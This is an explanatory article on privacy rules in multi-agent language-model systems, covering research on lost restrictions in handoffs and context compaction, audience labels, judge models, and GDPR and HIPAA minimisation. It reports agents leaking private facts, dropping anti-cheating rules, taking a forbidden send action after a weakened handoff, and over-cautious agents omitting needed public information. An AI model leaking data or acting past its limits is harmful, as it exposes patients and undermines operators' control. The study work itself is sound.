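The billing agent can't tell that a restriction existed. If it copies the sentence into a note to the insurer, it breaks the clinic's rule without disobeying any instruction it received. Xu and colleagues guard against this in MNC with software that forwards a message only to the recipients listed in the message's contract. Without such a contract, the rule exists only as words in a message, and the next summary may omit them.

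### What a shorter summary loses

Wang and colleagues measured this loss on their 36 BOUND-Handoff scenarios, the source of the redaction test described earlier. The transcripts contain 72 phrases that govern how a fact may be used. Two-thirds limit who may receive the fact or forbid disclosing it. The others mark a fact as unconfirmed or as something a person said in private.

A language model compared each handoff with the transcript. It gave a phrase 1 point if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened and 0 if it was missing. The survival score is the average of these points. The model scored the facts that the next agent needed in the same way.

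| Model | Restrictions, no hard limit | Restrictions, 40 words | Restrictions, 25 words | Task facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

With a 25-word limit, 25% to 39% of the restrictions disappeared completely, depending on the model, while no task facts did. An unnamed flagship model did no better, scoring 0.526 for restrictions and 0.983 for task facts.

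The averages somewhat overstate the danger to privacy, because the phrases that most clearly forbid disclosure survived best. On GPT-5-mini, audience limits scored 0.806 and outright bans 0.865, while remarks such as "Alex told me this privately" scored 0.285. The score for audience limits and bans alone fell from about 0.96 to 0.84 on GPT-5-mini and from 0.90 to 0.75 on DeepSeek-R1-32B. That is still a substantial loss, given that the transcripts average 29 words and a 25-word limit hardly forces any cuts. Most real conversations between agents are much longer.

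The loss was worse on text that Wang and colleagues hadn't written. They repeated the measurement on 493 records of agents at work from PrivacyLens, an older privacy benchmark. In short free-text summaries, restrictions scored 0.28 and task facts scored 0.95.

Telling the summariser to keep restrictions helped in some cases. On DeepSeek-R1-32B it raised the score for ordinary summaries from 0.781 to 0.949, but on GPT-5-mini the score was already 0.976 and fell slightly. Changing the label on the same text from "context" to "instructions" moved the score by at most 0.07, and did not always raise it. Wang and colleagues made this change to test their suspicion that models discard restrictions because they read them as background.

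### Longer tasks and longer chains

Single agents lose rules in a similar way. When an agent's working text gets too long, its software replaces most of the text with a summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One task was to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the rules was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

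These rules have the same weakness as privacy rules. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that someone mentioned once in conversation isn't recorded anywhere else.

One remedy is to store the rules separately from the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summarisers retained only 17% of users' standing instructions on average. Labelling an instruction as important helped only modestly. Retention was over 90% when a small model copied the instructions into a separate list, which the software attached to each summary. But the model read only the user's messages, so it would have missed a restriction that one agent gave another.

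Another remedy is to write every summary from the original record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that most of the loss along a chain of handoffs comes from agents summarising earlier summaries, and that going back to the record removes this loss. But if each agent does this itself, each has to see the whole record, which is the over-sharing that selective disclosure is meant to prevent. This remedy may also fail to protect the secret. When Wang and colleagues gave the final agent the full BOUND-Handoff transcript, including the restriction, the agent leaked the secret in 20 of 48 outputs on GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 on DeepSeek-R1-32B. A trusted service could write the summaries instead, but it would then hold everyone's data.

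Counting leaks at the end of a chain can miss the loss of restrictions along the way. In chains of three handoffs where agents recalled only part of the previous handoff, the survival score for restrictions fell by a further 0.38 on GPT-5-mini and 0.28 on DeepSeek-R1-32B between the first handoff and the third. Leaks did not rise steadily, because later agents sometimes lost the private fact as well as the restriction on sharing it.

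### How much the wording matters

A restriction can be passed on in wording too weak to prevent disclosure. Wang and colleagues tested this by including the private fact in every handoff and changing only the wording of the restriction. The table shows how many of 48 outputs contained the private phrase or a known alias. The numbers in parentheses come from a judge model that also looked for paraphrases.

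| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 (48) | 38 (47) | 35 (48) |
| "Use discretion" | 35 (44) | 24 (36) | 18 (31) |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 (10) | 5 (6) | 2 (1) |
| A statement that the fact is confidential | 2 (8) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| "Do not disclose", followed by the fact | 2 (2) | 2 (1) | 1 (2) |

Telling the agent to "use discretion" gave little protection, while explicit restrictions prevented nearly all of the leaks. "Use discretion" leaves the agent to work out which fact is sensitive and what discretion would mean. The largest improvement came from a polite request, so firmness seems to matter less than telling the agent what to avoid. In a related test on two of the models, no outputs leaked the private fact when the handoff left it out, so leaving it out is still safer than the best wording.

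Agents can also weaken a rule while still mentioning it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who reports that a document needs security approval before it leaves the company. In the handoff, the approval is described as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the document. Given a set of such weakened handoffs, agents chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. They never did so after the researchers restored the full restriction, including that approval was still missing and who could grant it. The handoffs came from procedures designed to put rules under pressure, so the 85.2% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work.

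Summaries occasionally add rules too. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves. Between 1.2% and 2.4% contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. These errors are much rarer than lost restrictions. An invented permission can do more harm than an invented restriction, which usually just causes an unnecessary request for approval.

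### Attaching a list of permitted audiences

If models can't reliably carry a rule in prose, the system can store it as data. Wang and colleagues tested a handoff in which each fact has a field listing its permitted audiences. At the clinic, it might look like this:

| Fact | Permitted audiences |
|---|---|
| John Smith is unavailable on Tuesday mornings | Scheduling agent, billing agent |
| He sees a therapist then | None |

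The receiving agent was told to mention a fact only if the intended audience was on its list. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked in none of 48 outputs, and Qwen3-32B leaked in four. In a later test with the same lists, DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked once.

**The lists were correct because the researchers made them from their own annotations of each scenario.** The result therefore shows what agents do with a perfect list, but not whether anyone can produce one. To see how much errors matter, Wang and colleagues deliberately changed some of the labels. Half of the errors permitted sharing a private fact, and the other half withheld a fact that the task needed.

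| Wrong labels | GPT-5-mini: leaks | GPT-5-mini: task success | DeepSeek-R1-32B: leaks | DeepSeek-R1-32B: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 100% | 0 of 48 | 100% |
| 5% | 2 of 48 | 99.0% | 3 of 48 | 97.9% |
| 10% | 4 of 48 | 94.8% | 4 of 48 | 97.9% |
| 20% | 9 of 48 | 93.8% | 9 of 48 | 89.6% |
| 30% | 11 of 48 | 90.6% | 15 of 48 | 86.5% |

Privacy and task success both declined gradually as more labels were wrong, so a slightly wrong list is still useful. With 20% of labels wrong, about 19% of outputs leaked, close to the 20.1% and 14.6% in the earlier test that relied on prompts and formats alone, although the handoffs differed. The label-error test covered only 12 scenarios, too few to measure the effect of a 5% error rate precisely.

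The lists didn't outperform an explicit written restriction, which led to no leaks on GPT-5-mini and one on each of the other models in the same series of tests. In this experiment the private facts stayed in the handoff, and protection depended on the model following the field. Misspelling the field's name caused leaks in 23 of 48 outputs on GPT-5-mini. The advantage of a list is that software can read it. An interceptor could use the list to delete the forbidden facts before the agent received them, though it would have to block a fact by default if the field was misspelled.

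The task was also easier than the clinic's. Every private fact had an empty list, so the agents never had to handle a fact that one recipient could have and another couldn't.

If a language model fills in the lists automatically, an error rate near zero looks unlikely for now. In *EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model sorts a user's memories into privacy categories and lists who may or may not learn each one. It chose the right category 94.0% of the time, but its decisions about disclosure were exactly right in only 68% of cases, up from 22% without the system. One such decision can depend on several labels, so this doesn't mean that 32% of the labels were wrong.

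Labels that record where a claim came from are easier to get right, because the conversation shows who supplied the claim but often doesn't show who else may hear it. In Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), *When Memory Becomes Authority*, a model labelled stored memories by whether the user, the assistant or a tool had supplied them. Its labels matched the reference labels 98.7% of the time, and attaching them cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero without reducing task success.

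Even a correct disclosure list has to stay attached to the fact it covers. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes storing restrictions as signed records that each agent inherits, so that agents can't rewrite them unnoticed. This protects the restrictions, but a model may still reword the fact so much that software no longer recognises it.

### Judging everyone downstream

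An audience list also treats each fact separately. It may permit disclosure to an agent that will pass the fact on, or to one that already knows something that makes the fact revealing. In June 2026, Lahjouji and Colaco wrote that the field's central unsolved problem is the lack of any way to state a privacy policy for an entire workflow and enforce it with a guarantee.

Wu and colleagues proposed a partial answer in October 2026. Their method, Task-Graph Contextual Integrity, starts from a plan of which agents will send work to which others. When an agent requests an item from memory, a judge model considers every planned transfer that could carry the item onwards, and what each recipient already knows. For an item of type *a* about person *d*, a set of transfers *P* is acceptable if

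CI(*d*, *u*, *v*, *a*, ρ | *D*(*v*)) = 1 for every transfer from *u* to *v* in *P*.

The first five terms are the parameters of contextual integrity, with ρ as the condition under which the data moves. *D*(*v*) records what recipient *v* has already received, and CI equals 1 when the judge finds the flow proper.

The record lets the judge catch compositional leakage, for example when an agent that already holds diagnoses filed under patient numbers asks for the matching names.

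The method has two modes, which differ in what happens when a later recipient shouldn't have the item. Suppose the clinic's work passes through a chain of four agents, for referrals, scheduling, reminders and transport. The referral agent requests the type of visit from memory, which is diabetic eye screening. The referral and scheduling agents need to know this, but the other two don't, because one only sends a text with the time and the other only books a taxi.

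| Planned transfer | Proper? | Full-Scope mode | Auto-Region mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory to referral agent | Yes | Blocked | Delivered |
| Referral agent to scheduling agent | Yes | Nothing to pass on | Delivered |
| Scheduling agent to reminder agent | No | Nothing to pass on | Removed from the message |
| Reminder agent to transport agent | No | Nothing to pass on | Nothing to pass on |

Full-Scope mode blocks the item at the start because the reminder agent, two steps later, isn't allowed to have it. This is very safe, but the referral agent can't write a referral without knowing the reason for it. Auto-Region mode lets the item travel as far as the last agent allowed to have it. A filter there compares each sentence of the outgoing message with the protected item and removes any that convey it, or blocks the whole message if it can't separate the item from the rest.

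Full-Scope mode is also more sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose all four agents are allowed to receive an item, but the judge wrongly rejects each transfer 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, Full-Scope mode releases the item only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). In Auto-Region mode, the first agent still gets it 95% of the time.

### Results on MAPLE-Bench

Wu and colleagues tested both modes on MAPLE-Bench, their set of 144 cases from healthcare, finance, human resources and everyday life. Each case has four agents, one or two of which are compromised, and 30 items in memory. The agents answer five multiple-choice questions, such as the earlier one about the rehabilitation call, using seven of the items. In the main test, the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the judge on GPT-5.6 Luna.

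| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures per case | Improper items that compromised agents saw | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 2.90 | 80.97% |
| Judge checks the first recipient and what it already knows | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.26% |
| Judge checks each transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.69% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.00% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.92% |

Auto-Region mode prevented about 91% of the unauthorised disclosures and lowered accuracy by one percentage point, or about seven of the 720 questions. Full-Scope mode prevented 96% and lowered accuracy by three points. Most operators would probably choose Auto-Region mode based on these numbers.

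Planning ahead did much better than checking each transfer as it happened, even though both methods examine the later recipients. The reason is unclear, but a judge given only the current message may have trouble recognising an item once agents have reworded it, while the Auto-Region filter checks for a specific item.

The small loss in accuracy depended on the judge. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the same Haiku agents and Haiku as the judge, then with Luna in both roles.

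| Agents | Judge | Accuracy with no protection | Auto-Region | Full-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Luna | 80.97% | 80.00% | 77.92% |
| Haiku | Haiku | 81.04% | 68.40% | 62.22% |
| Luna | Luna | 94.72% | 92.22% | 88.06% |

With Haiku as the judge, accuracy fell by 12.6 points in Auto-Region mode and 18.8 in Full-Scope mode. Accuracy without protection was almost the same as before, so the agents didn't cause the drop. The new judge presumably withheld more of the items needed to answer the questions. Multiple-choice accuracy may understate the loss, because an agent with no information still guesses one answer in four correctly. Operators would therefore have to test the judge on their own tasks before relying on the one-point figure.

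The judge also uses many tokens (words or parts of words). It used 133,100 per case in Auto-Region mode and 144,500 in Full-Scope mode, which is more than 26,000 for each multiple-choice question. Full-Scope mode used more tokens although it released less data, because later agents that hadn't received an item requested it from memory, and each request required another judgement.

Two features of the benchmark probably made the results better than a company should expect. The judge received written norms for each transfer, so it only had to apply them, not discover them. The plan of who sends work to whom also stayed fixed throughout each task, while real agents often change their plans. If the scheduling agent learned halfway through that John Smith needed an interpreter, the filter would block its message to an interpreting agent, because that agent wasn't in the plan.

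## Who decides what each agent may receive?

When John Smith needs an interpreter, someone has to decide whether an interpreting agent may receive his name, his language and the time of his visit. That decision can come from the application's developer, experts in the field, the person the data concerns, or a language model that judges each message as it arises.

| Source of the rule | What it knows best | Cost of upkeep | When the interpreter comes up |
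|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which data each agent and tool needs to run | An update whenever an agent or tool changes | The rules have no entry for the new agent, so a default applies |
| Domain experts | The customs and laws of the field | A review of each new kind of task | The experts are not on hand during the booking |
| The patient | Which facts he minds sharing, and with whom | A question to him about each new disclosure | He can answer, if he can read the question |
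| A language model | The current task and message | A model call for each message, and new tests after each model change | It can decide at once, but perhaps wrongly |

The developer and the experts overlook different things. A developer knows that the calendar service rejects a booking without a time, but may not think about what a receptionist shouldn't learn. Cui and colleagues' rules for a hospital system, for example, banned names and phone numbers but not medical conditions. A compliance officer would probably have noticed the omission, but might not know which fields the calendar service requires.

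Expert time is also expensive. Two experts rated every field in AgentLeak's 1,000 scenarios. The median scenario has 29 fields, so if the average is similar, they made roughly 58,000 ratings in total. A clinic has far fewer kinds of task, but it has to redo the ratings when those tasks change.

### Asking the patient

Only John Smith knows that his neighbour works in the billing office. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, suggests in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) letting people consent separately to each category of data, processing and recipient. It also suggests letting users set their own limits on what an agent does without approval.

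A patient who decided on each of 29 fields for each of five destinations would face 145 decisions, and the interpreting agent would add 29 more. Grouping the fields into six rows, as the clinic's table does, reduces the original 145 to 30. But then one answer covers diagnoses, test results and medication together, and a patient may feel differently about each.

A system could ask the user only when it is unsure, as Shi and colleagues' EPEAgents can. They tested it on synthetic profiles, so the results don't show how often real people would get such questions or how carefully they would answer. The AEPD warns that human oversight works only if the reviewer has enough information, skill and time. That advice concerns staff who supervise automated decisions, and a patient tapping "allow" on a phone is in a weaker position. Some of the data may also concern people who haven't been asked, such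 as relatives in a family medical history.

### Do models treat agents differently from people?

A language model can judge a disclosure that nobody foresaw, without bothering the patient. But its standards may shift with details that shouldn't matter.

*The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested whether models disclose more when they believe the recipient is a machine. The study gave four models a set of sensitive records, a data policy and a request. One sentence described the recipient as either a human user on a secure portal or an automated agent in a multi-agent system. The study also varied the reply format between plain text and JSON, a format with labelled fields, but kept the policy and records the same. The 222 scenarios produced 3,464 replies.

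| Recipient in the prompt | Replies with a leak, plain text | Replies with a leak, JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Human user | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

In plain text, calling the recipient an agent raised leakage by 11.5 percentage points. The leakage rates were high because the scenarios were adversarial. In a separate test without adversarial requests, leakage was 12%.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, "up to 23 percentage points". That figure comes from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose leak rate rose from 68.0% to 91.0%, but a follow-up test on the same model found no reliable effect (*p* = 0.558). The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o, whose rate rose by 12.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose by 7.2 points and Mistral Large's by 2.5, though Mistral already leaked in 94% of replies to humans, so its rate could not rise much further.

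The effect may not be specific to AI recipients. In a follow-up with GPT-4o on 100 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues added a third recipient, a human software engineer working on a data workflow. The model leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The gap between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.259), so GPT-4o may be less careful with anyone who sounds technical.

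JSON did not remove the difference between leaks to agents and leaks to humans for every model, even though the average difference almost vanished. With JSON, Claude still leaked 10.3 points more to agents than to humans, while Llama leaked 9.5 points less.

The researchers suspect that safety training is responsible, because it mostly uses conversations with people. In a pilot on a smaller Llama model, switching off one internal component made the model disclose a Social Security number to a human recipient. They present this explanation as a hypothesis for others to test.

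All four models are old, and they were writing replies rather than judging whether someone else's message was proper. A separate judge might be more consistent. Still, an operator could reduce the risk by telling the judge what the recipient's duties are and what data it may receive, without saying whether it is a person or a program.

### Do agents copy each other's disclosures?

Earlier messages might also influence a model's judgment. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated 25 days of a Reddit-like social network with 2,533 agents. The agents ran on three versions of GPT-5, and each had a private profile with about 97 details of its human user. They wrote 111,209 posts and replies across 124 communities, and a judge model checked each one for private information.

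A reply leaked 12.8% of the time when it followed a leaking reply, compared with 1.6% when it followed a clean one. The paper's abstract accordingly says that agents were eight times more likely to disclose after seeing a peer do so. (Its introduction says 5.1 times, without explaining the difference.)

The comparison doesn't establish that agents copied each other, because topic could produce the same pattern. Over 16% of messages leaked in a community for introductions, compared with under 2% in some technical ones. Suppose that no agent influences another, and that a tenth of replies are in communities where 16% of messages leak and the rest are in communities where 0.3% do. Replies would then leak about 14% of the time after a leak and 1.6% of the time after a clean message. These invented rates nearly reproduce the reported gap. Comparing replies within the same community would be a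 better test.

In a second experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed agents from seven models, one at a time, in frozen copies of the network. Some copies contained planted posts that made disclosure look normal. An instruction to keep private information private cut leaking messages by 79% for GPT-5 (from 2,296 to 482) but by only 20% for GPT-4o (from 2,624 to 2,102).

These agents were socialising, not working on a joint task, so their leak rates are weak evidence about a clinic. The closest parallel would be a shared thread in which the records agent has already posted John Smith's whole chart, and a later agent takes this as normal. An operator could protect a judge from such influence by showing it one message at a time, as Priyanshu and colleagues did with the judge that detected leaks. But a judge that sees no history can't notice when a harmless-looking message reveals a secret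 in combination with earlier ones. A list of what each recipient already holds, like the record in Wu and colleagues' method, would give the judge that history without showing it the other agents' messages.

### Splitting the judgment among agents

Another approach is to split the judgment among several agents with narrower jobs. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses three. An extractor lists the events in a meeting transcript, a checker sorts them into private and public, and an executor writes the summary.

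In their main test, people at a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague as well as public matters, and the colleague joins later. The summary should leave out the secret but include the public information. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Set-up | Leaked the secret | Omitted public information | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
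| Three agents, private items labelled | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Three agents, private items labelled, executor can't see the transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Three agents, checker passes on only public items | 15.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |

The abstract reports an 18-point reduction in leakage "while preserving the fidelity of public content". The 18 points come from the third row, where omissions rose from 12% to 20%, so most of the gain in privacy came with a loss of useful content. The fourth row is a better result because leakage fell by 14.5 points and omissions didn't rise. But the margins of error are around six points, so the ranking of the three-agent versions is uncertain.

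A single agent that reasoned step by step leaked the least but left out public information in a third of cases, so an agent that is cautious about what it shares can do the same damage as blanket redaction.

The best arrangement also depended on the model. With Llama-3.1-70B, passing on only public items while letting the executor see the transcript cut leakage from 29.5% to 3.0% and omissions from 23.5% to 19.5%. On PrivacyLens, the older benchmark of agents at work, the three-agent versions raised the share of cases in which private data was protected by 15 to 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

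This is decent evidence that a separate checker improves the final text. It doesn't address internal channels, because the extractor and the checker both handle the secret. Li and colleagues also note that someone has to write the checker's rules by hand for each field, such as medicine or law, possibly with a specialist's help.

### What European law asks

Whoever writes the rules has to follow the law. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimization, which means that data must be adequate as well as limited. Under the UK's version, according to the ICO, people have a right to have data completed if it is inadequate for its purpose.

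What counts as necessary depends on the purpose. Article 5(1)(b) requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate", according to the official text reproduced in EdLaw's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*. A purpose such as "arrange follow-up visits and confirm insurance cover" leaves the clinic's agents plenty of room to coordinate, while one as broad as "assist patients" would seem to justify almost anything. The ICO's *Tech futures*, its 2026 report on AI agents, lists overly broad purposes among the risks.

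The AEPD applies the principle to each operation as well as to the whole task. In its example of an agent that answers email, checking a message's grammar doesn't require the recipient's name, while sending the message requires the name but no analysis of the content. This is similar to the clinic's table, which lists different data for each job. The regulator also recommends asking narrower questions. For example, an agent can ask the organiser whether an employee is on a guest list instead of downloading everyone's names.

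### What American health law asks

HIPAA, the main health privacy law in the United States, has a "minimum necessary" standard that requires reasonable efforts to limit health information to what is needed for a given purpose. *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), defines a "use" under HIPAA as sharing within an organisation and a "disclosure" as sharing with someone outside it.

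HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department, exempts disclosures to health care providers for treatment. It also exempts disclosures that the patient has authorised. But the treatment exemption doesn't cover uses inside one organisation, as the department explains in HHS's *FAQ 208*. If the agents' messages count like any other transfer, the standard would apply as follows:

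| Message from the clinic's records agent | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|
| To a hospital specialist's agent, for treatment | No, because the recipient is a provider |
| To the clinic's own agent that checks medicines | Yes, because this is an internal use |
| To the clinic's own billing agent | Yes |
| To a scheduling agent that an outside company runs | Yes, because the company isn't treating the patient |

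The exemption removes a limit but doesn't require anyone to send more. The clinic could still send the specialist only the relevant results.

The rules also allow data sharing within an organisation. Under the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, an organisation must identify which classes of staff need access to data, which categories they need and under what conditions. This amounts to a table of recipients and fields, much like the clinic's. A role may have access to entire medical records if the policy specifically justifies it. The clinic could therefore let its medicine-checking agent see the whole medication list, and perhaps the whole chart.

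### Messages inside one organisation

How these duties apply is less clear when both the sender and the recipient are programs that belong to one clinic. HIPAA's access rules refer to classes of persons in the "workforce", and the eCFR defines a person as a human being or a legal entity such as a company. As of July 2026, the definitions didn't mention software agents. One could treat an agent as a tool of the employee it works for, so that two agents serving the same receptionist could share everything she may see. Treating each agent as a separate role with its own limits would protect patients better, but the text doesn't clearly require it.

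Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that the AEPD regards agents as a technical means of processing data, and that the organisation deploying them, here the clinic, remains responsible under the GDPR. This leaves open whether "necessary" refers to the booking as a whole, in which case one allowed set for all the agents might be enough, or to each agent's step, in which case the clinic needs a separate set for each recipient. The AEPD's email example favours the second reading, but the regulator describes its guide as introductory. The ICO's report isn't formal guidance either, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*.

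### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

A fixed table is easy to audit. A compliance officer can read it before the system runs, and if a patient complains, the clinic can point to the row that allowed the disclosure. This matters legally because the ICO expects organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. A model's rulings are harder to defend if they change with the description of the recipient or when the operator switches models, as happened with Wu and colleagues' judge.

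The argument for using judgment is that no table of rules can anticipate every need, such as John Smith's need for an interpreter. Applying fixed rules also takes some judgment, because it usually takes a language model to detect facts whose meaning makes them sensitive.

HIPAA combines the two approaches for disclosures outside an organisation. Its rules, as published in the eCFR, allow standard protocols for routine disclosures but require individual review of the others, under criteria written in advance. This division would suit agents too, if exceptions are rare. Suppose the clinic handles 1,000 bookings a week and a review takes five minutes. If 2% of bookings need something outside the table, the reviews take staff under two hours a week. If 30% do, they take 25 hours, and the clinic will be tempted to hand them to a model. The regulation doesn't specify whether a model's review would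 count.

A reasonable compromise is to let a model withhold data that the table allows an agent to receive, but require a person's approval before it releases anything the table does not allow. The model's mistakes would then cause some bookings to fail but would not leak private data. For the interpreter, the model could prepare a request to send John Smith's name, his language and the time of the visit, and a receptionist could approve it in a few seconds. If such requests became common, the clinic could add a column to the table for the interpreting agent.
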